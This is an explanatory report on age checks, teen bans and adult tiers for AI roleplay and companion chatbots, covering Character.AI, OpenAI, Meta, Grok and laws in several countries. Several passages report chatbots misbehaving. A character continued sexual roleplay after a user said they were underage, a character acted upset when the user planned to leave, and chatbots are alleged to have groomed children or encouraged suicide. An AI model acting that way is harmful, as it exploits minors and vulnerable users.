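# Can age checks and separate adult tiers make permissive AI roleplay chatbots safe?

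## What are permissive roleplay chatbots, and what would gating them involve?

A permissive roleplay chatbot is an AI system that plays characters with few limits on sexual, violent or emotionally intense content. The user types a line of dialogue or a stage direction, and the software answers as a mafia boss, a wizard or a jealous boyfriend. Both adults and minors (people under 18) use these products. Families of teenagers who died by suicide have sued one of the largest operators, and American and Australian regulators have questioned several operators. A common proposal is to check users' ages, keep the products permissive for adults, and give minors a restricted version or no access.

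### How the products work

Each product runs on a language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce a plausible continuation of whatever text it receives. A roleplay service puts a character description before the conversation, and the model replies in that character's manner. On Character.AI, the best documented of these services, users write the descriptions. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes the form they fill in. Creators enter a name and an opening greeting, and can add a tagline, a description and a longer definition, all of which go to the model. New characters are public unless the creator chooses otherwise, so strangers can find them and start chatting. The researchers gathered the descriptions of 5.76 million characters between April and August 2025. Users can also write a character for themselves and chat in that role.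 Character.AI had more than 20 million monthly users, according to *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (Blake, Carter and Velloso, 2026).

Kieserman's team closely read 2,468 of the descriptions and 2,078 Reddit posts by users. Much of what they found resembles romantic fiction. The typical intimate character is a young man with power over the user, and many of these scenarios involve violence. Other users wanted open-ended fantasy stories with no romance. The descriptions record what creators hoped for, and the model's actual output may have been milder or worse.

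The model keeps no memory between replies, so the app resends the earlier conversation each time. Many products also store facts about the user and add them to later chats. The effect on users can still be strong. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, writes that companions "talk back, remember details, and can seem caring or intimate."

Developers train a chatbot's model to refuse some requests, hidden instructions specify what it should avoid, and separate filters can scan what the user writes and what the model returns. An operator can loosen any of these limits, for everyone or only for certain accounts, and an adult tier is often just the same model with some of them relaxed. The limits can also fail. Kieserman and colleagues confirmed that Character.AI ran a keyword filter on new characters, yet they found one described as a pedophile, and it was still up several months after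 they reported it. Some users complained that characters escalated sex and violence inappropriately, while many wanted more than the service allowed.

Three types of product offer this kind of chat. Dedicated roleplay apps such as Character.AI have large libraries of characters and present the chat as fiction. Companion apps such as Replika offer a single lasting friend or partner whom the user customizes. General assistants with an adult mode are tools for work and homework that adults can switch to a looser setting; OpenAI planned such a mode for ChatGPT. These types overlap. *Talking to machines*, from the regulator eSafety, notes that assistants and companions now share features such as memory, personalization and human-like conversation. eSafety's *From homework to heartache* adds that many children already take personal problems to ordinary assistants, so a rule that covered only apps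 sold as companions would miss those conversations.

### How many people use them

Surveys rarely ask about permissive roleplay directly, so the size of its audience has to be estimated from answers to related questions, which agree fairly well for American adults. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults from February 2026. In that survey, 49% used chatbots, 10% used them for emotional support or advice, 4% used them for companionship, and 3% used Character.AI, which would be roughly eight million people. Adults under 30 used chatbots for emotional support at double the overall rate, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

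*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, reports a much larger number. It counts 27% of adult internet users in the United States as "AI companion users," based on a May 2026 survey. But the label includes anyone who had used an AI model to amuse themselves in the previous six months. Within that group, 17% had roleplayed "various scenarios" they might face, and 9% had used AI for romantic chat. That is about 4.6% and 2.4% of adult internet users, which is close to Pew's figures. Even the 4.6% probably overstates the relevant kind of roleplay, since rehearsing a job interview would count.

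Figures for teenagers vary widely. The most quoted is that 72% of American teenagers have used an AI companion, from a survey of 1,060 people aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025 by Common Sense Media (2025), a nonprofit that studies children's media. In the same survey, 33% had used companions for social interaction and relationships, a category that includes roleplay, and The Post Millennial reported that 8% had used them for romantic or flirtatious exchanges. Pew Research Center (2026) asked American teenagers of the same ages about chatbots in general in autumn 2025, and found that 16% had used one for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. In Australia, eSafety surveyed 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 in February and March 2026. It found that 78% had used an AI assistant and only 8% a companion, though 54% had used one or the other for personal or social reasons, according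 to MLex's *Australian children turn to AI for personal, social reasons, report shows* (2026).

The gap between 72% and 8% is too wide to be a difference between two countries. The surveys' wording and the younger children in the Australian sample probably explain most of it. Common Sense Media told its respondents that companions are "like digital friends or characters", a description a teenager could easily apply to a joke character tried once. A survey by the polling firm Gallup, covered in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026), found that 33% of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries had used AI as a companion, but that sample mixes minors with young adults. The single-digit figures are the better guide to sexual or romantic roleplay by minors.

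Many of the heaviest users seem to be minors. Blake and colleagues studied 4,172 members of Character.AI's official group on Discord, a chat platform, and found that half of the most engaged were 13 to 17. Discord's users skew young, so minors' share of all Character.AI users was presumably lower. Nominal age limits have not kept younger children off chatbots in general. The most popular ones require users to be at least 13, yet nearly half of American 9- to 12-year-olds have used a chatbot or companion, according to a survey published in October and reported in Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026).

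### The alleged harms

The complaints against these products fall into three groups, and an age check bears on each of them differently.

One group concerns minors who encounter sexual or violent material. Futurism describes two early lawsuits that allege Character.AI's technology sexually and emotionally abused several minors. One of them was Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide after intimate and sexually explicit conversations with its characters. These allegations concern particular children, but Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) gives a sense of how common milder encounters are. In March 2026, 17% of chatbot users aged 9 to 17 said that a chatbot had shown or told them something that wasn't OK or wasn't meant for their age, and only a third of those had told a trusted adult. The question covered every kind of chatbot and the children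 judged for themselves what counted, so the figure is a loose measure of exposure to explicit material.

Emotional dependence and worsening mental illness are another group of risks, and they affect adults as well as minors. Setzer's death belongs in this group too. Among the adult companion users whom the Imagining the Digital Future Center surveyed, 36% felt emotionally connected to at least one AI tool, 24% would miss talking to AI about personal matters "a lot," and 15% said their chatbot at times made them feel less in touch with reality. Some wrote that they told their chatbot about suicidal thoughts they kept from other people. Kieserman and colleagues collected 830 Reddit posts in which Character.AI users discussed what they called addiction. None of this establishes that chatbots cause these problems. Gallup found more loneliness among young people who used AI as a friend, but Gault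 reports that its researchers said they could not tell which came first.

The remaining content is unlawful for everyone, above all sexual material involving children. In a review of four services (Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI), eSafety found that most did not warn users that seeking or creating such material could be a crime, and most did not direct users who talked about suicide or self-harm toward help. The services lacked robust safeguards against generating abuse material, and most did not consistently monitor the inputs and outputs of all their models, according to Digital Watch's *Australian regulator warns AI companions expose children to serious online risks*. Proving their age gives adults no right to this material, and a looser adult tier, if anything, gives the operator more to monitor.

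### Age checks and where to put the gate

Age assurance means any method of establishing whether a user is above a given age. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) groups these methods by the evidence they use.

- Age verification relies on an authoritative record. The user shows an identity document, or a bank or government agency that already knows the user's age confirms it.
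- Age estimation works from a physical feature, usually a photograph or video of the face, which software converts into a likely age. Some services estimate from records tied to an email address instead.
- Age inference is a guess from behavior: what the user asks about, how they write, at what hours they are active.
- Parental consent moves the decision to a parent, who approves the child's access. It presupposes that the service can tell who is a child and who is the parent.
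- Self-declaration means that the user ticks a box or types a birth date and nobody checks it.

Lueks and colleagues mention self-declaration only for completeness, because it provides no assurance of a user's age, and British rules for pornography sites explicitly reject it. Biometric Update reports that it was nonetheless the main safeguard at all four companion services the Australian regulator reviewed.

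Segmentation means giving age groups different versions of a product or barring one group from part of it. ChatGPT is a current example. OpenAI infers users' ages, rather than verifying them, from signals such as the types of questions they ask. It moves anyone who appears to be under 18 into a teen version that blocks romantic and sexual chat. ABC News' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* (2026) describes the arrangement, which began in August.

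An operator also has to decide how much of the service to put behind the age check. A whole-service gate covers all of it. For example, a pornography site that British law requires to keep out under-18s can check each visitor's age before showing any pages. A content gate covers only the adult part of a service otherwise open to all ages. Character.AI adopted one in November 2025, when it barred under-18s from open-ended chat but still let them make videos, stories and streams with its characters, as K-12 Dive reported.

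Lueks and colleagues point out that protecting minors online requires sorting users by age, sorting content by suitability, and then matching the two. An operator that gates its whole service can skip sorting content, at least for the purpose of protecting minors, since no minor should be there. An operator that gates only some content still has to sort it. A film board can rate a film before anyone buys a ticket, but a chatbot composes each reply on the spot, so the operator of a restricted version has to control text that does not exist until a child asks for it. Any teen version that keeps open-ended chat faces this harder task, which Character.AI avoided by withdrawing such chat for minors altogether.

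### Three conditions

The proposal can work only if minors stay out of the permissive version, the restricted version stays restricted in actual use, and adults using the permissive version are acceptably safe. Most public debate is about keeping minors out, which would not ensure the other two conditions.

Even if an age check never made a mistake, a 15-year-old sent to the restricted version would still be talking to a language model, and the check would have no influence on what the model wrote next. The check also wouldn't help one adult in the Elon survey, who described severe bipolar and anxiety disorders and told a chatbot about them "all the way up to and including suicide," because that person would honestly pass it. An operator can avoid the problem with the restricted version by barring minors entirely, but it is still responsible for its adult users, and some of the teenagers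 it turns away will look for another chatbot.

A restricted version may also need to limit emotional attachment, because a chatbot with all the sex and violence removed could still be unsafe for a lonely 15-year-old. When Character.AI closed open-ended chat to minors, it cited questions about how such chat affects teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly," as quoted by K-12 Dive. OpenAI appears to share the concern about attachment. According to ABC News, it prevents its teen version from suggesting that it has personal feelings toward the user. Adults can become attached too, but most operators would leave the features that encourage attachment in the adult version.

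## What happened when chatbot companies tried to separate adults from minors?

In October 2025, about two weeks apart, OpenAI and Character.AI each announced a split between adults and minors. OpenAI promised adults more than they already had, while Character.AI took its main product away from minors. Meta later took an approach similar to Character.AI's. xAI had already released sexualized characters.

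### OpenAI's adult mode

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that ChatGPT would soon write erotica for verified adults, on the principle that the company should "treat adult users like adults." OpenAI had already relaxed its written rules in February 2025 to allow erotica in appropriate contexts, as Nolan reported in *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’* (2025). Altman posted without warning employees, hours after OpenAI had introduced a council of advisers on well-being, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarizes Wall Street Journal reporting.

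OpenAI relied on age inference, using software to estimate whether a user was an adult. Users it could not classify with confidence would get the under-18 version, and misclassified adults could appeal with a selfie or an identity document. Most adults would therefore never have to prove their age, but neither would minors whom the software mistook for adults, which at times reportedly happened to about 12% of minors.

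OpenAI briefed the council in January 2026, and its members unanimously opposed the plan. They argued that AI-generated erotica could foster unhealthy emotional dependence and that minors would find ways around the age check. One member pointed to ChatGPT users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, and warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach." Employees also worried about compulsive use, a drift toward more extreme material, and users letting their real relationships lapse. OpenAI told the council it still intended to go ahead.

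The mode was also hard to build. OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual material, and engineers had more trouble than expected getting them to produce it reliably. When the engineers trained the models on data with sexual content, the models also wrote scenes of bestiality and incest that were difficult to filter out, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). OpenAI narrowed the planned launch to text, with no erotic images, voice or video, but still struggled to permit erotica while reliably blocking non-consensual scenes and sexual material involving children. Relaxing one limit for adults had weakened others that OpenAI wanted to keep for everyone, so it could not create an adult tier just by checking ages and lifting that one limit.

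OpenAI first planned to launch its adult mode in December 2025, then moved the date to the first quarter of 2026. In early March it postponed the launch again without setting a new date, saying that it was prioritizing other products but still planned to release the mode. Later that month it put the mode on hold indefinitely and said it wanted to do "long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachments" before deciding whether to release anything. Some investors had asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside," and some employees doubted that the product fitted the company's mission of benefiting humanity, as The Star's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* also reports.

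Outsiders can't tell how much each objection mattered. But the reason OpenAI gave publicly was about how these chats affect users, including adults, and better age software would not settle that. In September 2026, the mode still had no launch date and ChatGPT kept its existing restrictions on erotic content, according to the Brazilian newspaper Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

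OpenAI did release the restricted half of its plan. On August 18, 2026, it began moving users into ChatGPT for Teens if they had given an age of 13 to 17 or if its software estimated that they were under 18. It expected to finish worldwide within two weeks (Constantin, *ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). Users did not have to open new accounts. OpenAI blocked sexual and romantic chat and instructed the model not to call itself a friend or encourage emotional dependence. Teenagers get more frequent reminders to take a break than adults do, and families can set hours when the chatbot is unavailable. Because parental controls work only if the teenager and the parent both opt in, OpenAI wanted the teen version to be safe without them, it told the Associated Press in a report carried by ABC News. Common Sense Media soon found that protections OpenAI had advertised were not working as promised, according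 to *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

OpenAI ended up using age inference to add limits for minors, without removing any for adults. This makes age-inference errors less serious. If the software fails to identify a 15-year-old as a minor, the teenager gets ordinary ChatGPT, whereas the same mistake could have given them access to erotica if there were an adult mode.

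### Character.AI's ban

Character.AI announced on October 29, 2025, that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by November 25. In the meantime, it capped their chats at two hours a day and planned to lower the cap over the following weeks. The company cited inquiries from regulators and was also facing several lawsuits over young users, Nolan reported in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (2025). Its chief executive at the time, Karandeep Anand, told The New York Times that "for teen users, chatbots are not the way for entertainment." Minors could still read their old conversations, according to *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*.

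Character.AI built its own age model to find minors, which draws on conversations, other activity on the platform and any linked social media accounts. Users it flags can prove their age through Persona, a company that checks selfies and identity documents. Fewer than 10% of the service's monthly users had said they were under 18. According to *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), an account of a court filing by the states from the small news site Bot Mutiny, Kentucky's attorney general later drew a similar share from the company's own records, about 2.1 million of 21.6 million American accounts.

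Both figures are based on ages that users entered themselves. The states argue that Character.AI had no adequate age verification from 2022 through 2025 and probably recorded many minors as adults. If the states are right, the age model has to identify users who had already given a false age, often years before the ban.

Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports that Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for some of the families suing, said no other company had taken responsibility in this way in 30 years of litigation. Meetali Jain, whose Tech Justice Law Project represents several plaintiffs, called the ban a good first step but said Character.AI had not explained how it would verify ages or addressed how suddenly losing access might affect teenagers who had come to depend on its characters. She also objected that the features that encourage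 dependence remained available to adults, and predicted that the next wave of lawsuits would concern them.

Most of what is known about the results of Character.AI's ban comes from states in dispute with the company. Kentucky sued on January 8, 2026, alleging that children could easily get around the ban by entering a false birthday, The Record reported. A Character.AI spokesperson replied that the company had been talking to the attorney general's office for months and was disappointed by the lawsuit. Kentucky also objected to Stories, a feature still open to minors, who use it to set up scenes between characters instead of chatting with them. The state alleges that some of these scenes depict explicit relationships and violence. If so, Character.AI still has to control some of the content it offers minors, even with the ban.

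In October 2026 a coalition of state attorneys general added that the ban applied only to minors whom Character.AI correctly identified. These claims by the company's opponents describe plausible ways the ban could fail, but they don't show how often it does.

Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating under court supervision, on October 12, 2026, less than a year after the ban. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), citing a court declaration by current chief executive Colin Adams, reports that the company spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025, while its revenue from all sources peaked at $5.3 million a month. Even before the ban, computing alone cost roughly twice what the company earned in its best month, which suggests that losing teenagers did not cause the bankruptcy. By August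 2026 it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, which it described as an improvement.

In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds." *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that legal costs contributed, but that by the company's own account the business was unsustainable even without them. Neither source lists the ban as a cause. Character.AI may well have lost some subscriptions and advertising because of the ban, but the published figures don't show how much.

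Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC won Character.AI at auction in early December. The bid was worth more than $32 million in cash and other consideration, according to the company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash at $24.7 million and notes that a court hearing was still to come. Investors had valued the company at $1 billion in 2023. Forty-two attorneys general had tried to stop a sale of users' chats, as Hong reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (2026).

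### Grok's companions and Meta's withdrawal

In 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, added a "companion mode" to its chatbot Grok that let users talk with several characters, including Ani, a highly sexualized anime persona. Common Sense Media assessed Grok in January 2026 and found that it did not ask users to prove their age, so a minor could get in by giving a false age.

Regulators moved against Grok mainly because people had used it to make fake sexual images of real people, including children. The images drew condemnation around the world, according to The Star. In January 2026, Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, and the European Commission each opened an investigation into X, the social network where the images were spreading. Ofcom's questions included whether X used effective age checks to keep children away from pornography. But the main complaint was about harm to the people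 pictured, and checking the ages of the people making the images would not have protected them. The episode is therefore weak evidence either way about whether an age check on Ani would have worked.

Reuters obtained internal Meta guidelines suggesting that the company's chatbot could hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta said the examples were inaccurate and that it had removed them. In October 2025 the company promised controls that would let parents block AI characters on Facebook, Instagram and the Meta AI app, or see summaries of the topics their teenagers discussed with the characters.

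In January 2026, before parents had those controls, Meta said it would suspend teenagers' access to all its AI characters until a new version was ready. The suspension covered accounts with a teenager's birthday and accounts whose owners claimed to be adults but whom Meta's age-prediction software flagged as possible minors. Teenagers could still use Meta's general assistant.

### What young users wrote about losing access

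Teenagers were upset when Character.AI's ban took effect, as Jones reported in *Teens are upset that they can’t speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore*. A September 2026 study describes in more detail both what young users say about restrictions and the dependence that the restrictions are partly meant to prevent.

For *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), Namvarpour, Chang and Razi searched 895,600 public posts from 260 Reddit communities for terms connected with attachment, distress and overuse, which left 9,884 posts. A language model then picked out the posts probably written by someone aged 13 to 17, based on stated ages and mentions of things like parents, teachers and exams. Removing duplicates, deleted text and very short posts left 5,608. The model extracted passages from these, prioritizing dependence, distress and the replacement of human support. The researchers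 kept only passages that matched the original post word for word, which left 17,053 passages from 3,930 posts. Software grouped similar passages, and two of the researchers reviewed the groups and arranged 53 topics under seven themes.

The age labels seem fairly good. In a test on 1,000 posts, about 95% of the posts that the model labeled as teenagers' were labeled correctly, though it missed about a quarter of the posts teenagers wrote. Nobody confirmed the writers' real ages. The choice of posts is a larger limitation. The researchers searched for posts about attachment and trouble, on a site where people with strong feelings about a chatbot are especially likely to write, so the study can show what some young users experience but not how common those experiences are. The researchers paraphrased the posts they printed to keep readers from tracing the writers.

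Some of these users agreed that minors need protection but thought total bans were too broad. One wrote that many teenagers use the apps for comfort, creativity and getting through hard moments, not mainly for sexual content. Another wanted sensible limits for younger users and a block on sexual material, which is roughly what OpenAI later set out to build. A third had used an app to manage their mental health but could no longer do so because they were a minor.

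Another user quit a platform after it switched their account to a restricted mode and asked for a face scan. The user feared hackers and losing their anonymity. The check never established the user's age, so it may have driven away an adult, though an operator might count it as a success because a possible minor left the adult version.

Other posts give reasons for restriction. One user told a character that they were underage, and the character continued with sexual language and unwanted touching in the story. Another described a character that seemed upset whenever the user planned to be away, and some felt guilty about pursuing someone at school, even though they knew the chatbot wasn't real. One had a panic attack after waking up to find the site down. It's hard to know what a company should do about a user like that, because such dependence is a good reason to end access but also makes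 it more dangerous to do so abruptly.

Character.AI's month of shrinking time limits was a partial answer. Namvarpour and colleagues also want companies to give users control over what a chatbot remembers, a way to take their data with them, and technical and emotional support for leaving.

### How the cases compare

None of these companies has run the proposal in full, with a permissive version for adults, a restricted one for minors and a dependable age check between them. OpenAI has a restricted version but no permissive one. Character.AI and Meta withdrew character chat from minors instead of making it milder, and Character.AI's adult service still refuses much of what fans of permissive roleplay ask for. Grok had permissive characters but no dependable age check. These cases are therefore better evidence of why companies retreat from this arrangement than of how well it works.

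OpenAI, Character.AI and Meta sort their users in much the same way. They start from the birthday on the account and run software that looks for minors among users listed as adults. OpenAI and Character.AI ask for a selfie or a document only when someone disputes the result, which is convenient for adults. But missing a minor matters more at Character.AI than at OpenAI, because Character.AI's age check controls access to its whole roleplay service.

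The companies also had different amounts to lose. OpenAI could easily shelve erotica because it was a side project. Open-ended chat was Character.AI's main product, and the company stopped offering it to minors only after families had sued and regulators had begun asking questions. A smaller roleplay company that hasn't drawn lawsuits or regulators' attention has less reason to cut minors off.

No law required Character.AI to adopt its ban, and a new owner may not keep it. Adams has said that the buyer is committed to the platform's safety standards. But the attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that the ban "could be rolled back at any time, including by a purchaser."

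## What do laws require, and what do the rival proposals ask for?

Several governments now require age checks for some chatbots or plan to. Much of this law began with pornography sites, and rules written for pictures and video can miss a chatbot that writes equally explicit text.

### Britain's "highly effective" standard

Under Britain's Online Safety Act 2023, a service that publishes pornography must ensure that under-18s are "not normally able to encounter" it, using age verification or age estimation that is "highly effective" at telling children from adults. This duty has applied since January 2025 to services that publish their own pornography, and since July 2025 to those that let users post it. A service can check users' ages before they enter the service or only before they reach the pornography, but it can't show them any pornography until they pass. In September 2026 Ofcom (2026)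 fined one provider £700,000 for having no age checks, plus £30,000 for failing to answer a legally binding request for information.

Ofcom chose not to define "highly effective" by a number such as 99% accuracy, according to SCL's *Ofcom publishes final guidance on age checks to protect children online*. Instead, Ofcom's *Guidance on highly effective age assurance and other Part 5 duties* (2025) sets four criteria:

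- Technical accuracy is how well a method determines age in laboratory tests. Services that estimate age should also set a challenge age, a threshold above 18 such as 25, and ask anyone who appears younger for other proof.
- Robustness is how well the method works in actual use. Services must guard against tricks that children can easily find and are likely to try.
- Reliability means that the method gives reproducible results and draws on trustworthy evidence.
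- Fairness means avoiding or minimizing bias. The law firm Wiggin gives the example of face software that is less accurate for some ethnic groups.

Ofcom also lists seven methods that can meet the standard:

- Open banking: with the user's consent, a bank confirms that the user is over 18, without passing on the date of birth.
- Photo-ID matching: software compares an uploaded identity document with an image of the user.
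- Facial age estimation.
- Mobile-network checks: British networks block adult sites on a phone until the account holder proves to be an adult, so a service can ask whether the block is still on.
- Credit-card checks: British card issuers must confirm that applicants are at least 18, so a service can ask the issuer to approve the card.
- Email-based estimation: software looks at where else someone has used an email address, for instance with a mortgage lender.
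- Digital identity services: the user proves their age once, stores the result in a digital wallet, and shares only the fact that they are an adult.

A service that uses a listed method can still fail to comply if it sets the method up badly. Ofcom does not accept typed birth dates, tick boxes, debit cards or terms of service as sufficient on their own.

Age inference is not on the list. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) urges services that rely on inference to replace or supplement it unless they have reliable evidence that it is highly effective. OpenAI, Character.AI and Meta all rely on inference for their chatbots. If Britain applied this standard to them, they would need either that evidence or another check for many more users.

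### Which chatbots British law covers

A chatbot falls under the Online Safety Act if it belongs to a service where users share content with one another, if it searches several websites or databases, or if it can generate pornography. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) confirms that a chatbot with none of these features is outside the Act.

The Act's pornography duty also excludes material that consists only of text, with or without emojis. A private chatbot that doesn't search the web can therefore write explicit sex scenes for a 14-year-old without triggering a duty to check ages. This is a major gap for permissive roleplay products, which mainly produce text.

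The duty applies if the same chatbot can produce pornographic images or audio, even when only one user sees the result. The company that makes the tool available is responsible. General-purpose tools that can make pornography are also covered, unless their safeguards actually prevent it. Forbidding pornography in the terms of service is not enough. Ofcom suggests blocking certain prompts, scanning the output, removing pornography from training data, and having testers try to defeat the protections.

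Services where users share content have broader duties. If they don't prohibit material that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, they must use highly effective age checks to keep children from it. Character.AI's public characters probably bring part of its service under these rules. But Ofcom notes that a chatbot covered by the Act can still generate content the Act doesn't regulate.

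Ofcom has begun to apply the pornography rules to companion apps. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into Novi, whose character chatbot had between 100,000 and 300,000 monthly users in Britain, according to SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service*.

The UK government plans to close the text gap. In June 2026 it announced that chatbots whose main purpose is to provide sexual relationships would be closed to under-18s. General chatbots would stay open to all ages, but users would have to prove they were over 18 before using sexually explicit features.

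In July, *Growing up in the online world* (2026), from Britain's technology department (DSIT), said the restriction also covers sexual roleplay and added mandatory breaks for all under-18s. It exempted chatbots typically used in business or customer service and left the exact definitions to later regulations. The government gave itself a year from July to introduce those regulations. According to the UK government's *Fact sheet* (2026), the first regulations, due by the end of 2026, concern social media for under-16s and should take effect in spring 2027.

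Separate rules cover illegal content. According to the law firm Clyde & Co, the Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it an offence to develop or supply chatbots that generate certain prohibited material, and lets ministers make regulations to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content.

### Germany and the European Union

Germany has required age checks since 2002. Its rules cover both sex and violence and are stricter for the most harmful material. As Lueks and colleagues explain, providers may offer hardcore pornography or extreme violence only in closed groups of verified adults. An approved system must reliably identify each member and then authenticate them at every visit. The repeated authentication should make it harder for a child to use a parent's verified account.

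Providers can use lighter methods for material that might only impair younger minors' development, such as a film rated 16 and over. They can show it late at night, attach electronic labels that filter software reads, rely on parental controls, or ask for an identity card number.

These rules suit films better than chatbots, because a chatbot operator that wanted the lighter duties would have to make sure its model never wrote anything that belonged in the closed group.

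EU law is less prescriptive. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms accessible to minors to take proportionate measures for their privacy, safety and security. The European Commission's guidelines encourage effective age assurance where risks are high, as with pornography and gambling. Their criteria for judging a method are its accuracy, reliability, robustness, intrusiveness and potential for discrimination. Unlike Ofcom's four criteria, these treat intrusiveness as a separate test, and if several methods work equally well, the platform must choose the least intrusive. Lueks and colleagues conclude that the EU recommends age checks, and perhaps politically expects them, but does not strictly require them. The Act's platform duties concern services that spread users' content to the public, so a private one-to-one chatbot may fall outside them.

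### Australia and China

Australia's industry codes, registered with eSafety in September 2025, explicitly cover companion chatbots and took effect for them in March 2026. Operators whose chatbots are at high risk of producing sexually explicit, seriously violent or self-harm material must check users' ages before giving them access to it. The codes cover conversations as well as images, so they apply to much of what British law leaves out.

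China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI services in December 2025. The draft required operators to identify probable minors, switch them to a minors' mode, and obtain a guardian's consent before offering a minor emotional companionship. Its requirements for users of all ages included a reminder after two hours of continuous use and a human to take over if someone expressed a clear intention of suicide. China bans pornography for adults too, so no operator there could lawfully offer an erotic tier.

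### The United States

American law has to satisfy the First Amendment. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold a Texas law that makes websites verify visitors' ages if more than a third of their content is sexual material harmful to minors. The main dispute was over the standard of review, which determines how strong a justification the state needs.

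The challengers wanted strict scrutiny, which requires a state to use the least restrictive means of serving a compelling interest. Few laws survive it. The majority applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to advance an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. It reasoned that states may keep such material from minors and that adults have no right to see it without proving their age, so the burden on adults was only incidental. The dissenters replied that adults have a right to this material and that Texas had burdened that right because of the material's content, so the state should have to satisfy strict scrutiny.

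*Paxton* helps a state that wants to require age checks for sexually explicit chatbots, but probably not one that wants them for violent or emotionally intense chatbots. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court applied strict scrutiny and struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. It's unclear whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output. In May 2025, the federal judge hearing the lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death was not prepared to hold at that stage that Character.AI's output was speech.

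California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, regulates companion chatbots without requiring operators to check ages. Every operator must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows a user is a minor, it must also remind them every three hours that they are talking to an AI and should take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. People injured by a violation can sue. Because the extra duties depend on what the operator knows, operators have some reason not to find out their users' ages.

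New York's companion law, in force since November 2025, avoids that incentive by applying the same rules to all users. Operators must respond to signs of suicidal thinking and regularly remind users that they are not talking to a human.

The federal GUARD Act would go much further. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in October 2025. It would ban AI companions for minors and require all chatbots to verify users' ages, according to Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school. Companies would face criminal penalties if their chatbots engaged in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicited them to harm themselves, according to Hawley's office (*Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill 22–0 on April 30, 2026, and it then awaited consideration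 by the full Senate, the law firm Covington reported.

### Permit it for adults, behind a check

The British plan uses gating and permitting, as Sam Altman did when he promised erotica to verified adults. It puts the age check in front of the explicit features, so adults keep access to lawful material and children keep the rest of the chatbot. Preserving children's access mattered a great deal to the UK government, whose consultation found that parents and young people valued chatbots most for finding information and supporting learning. A 15-year-old with dyslexia said she would struggle without one.

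However, this approach mainly addresses sex. CMS's *AI chatbots and child safety* (2026), from another law firm, reports criticism that a ban on chatbots with a sexual or romantic purpose would miss general companion apps, where users can create intimate characters and become dependent on them. The British government recognized part of this problem when it added mandatory breaks, but breaks limit time spent with a character without changing the character's behavior.

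### Bar minors from companions altogether

Senator Hawley wants to keep minors away from AI companions, including teen versions without sexual content. He told the committee that chatbots designed to imitate human relationships had groomed children and driven them to suicide.

Some British evidence supports this concern. In the consultation, 80% of respondents to the full questionnaire saw particular risks in chatbots that mimic friendship, as did 68% of respondents aged 16 to 21. People chose whether to respond, so we can't generalize these figures to the whole public. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that fights child sexual abuse imagery, wrote that companion chatbots that steer children toward sex can resemble groomers. In an account based on contacts with the helpline Childline, a 13-year-old girl said roleplay felt more real than the more explicit material she had seen online.

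A ban spares operators from having to maintain a safe teen version, but teenagers' protection then depends entirely on the age check and on the definition of a companion. In October 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have restricted minors' access to companion chatbots, partly because he worried it might lead to a total ban on minors using them. That worry is reasonable because assistants and companions now overlap so much. According to CMS, smaller developers also built services to attract the teenagers Character.AI had turned away, and these services are generally far less safe.

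### Regulate the design instead

CMS would rather have ministers address how companies design and deploy chatbots. England's education department already has standards of this kind for products used in schools. Under those standards, developers should not imply that a chatbot has emotions, try to cultivate a personal relationship with users, or design conversations to prolong use. The chatbot should also avoid phrases such as "No one else will understand."

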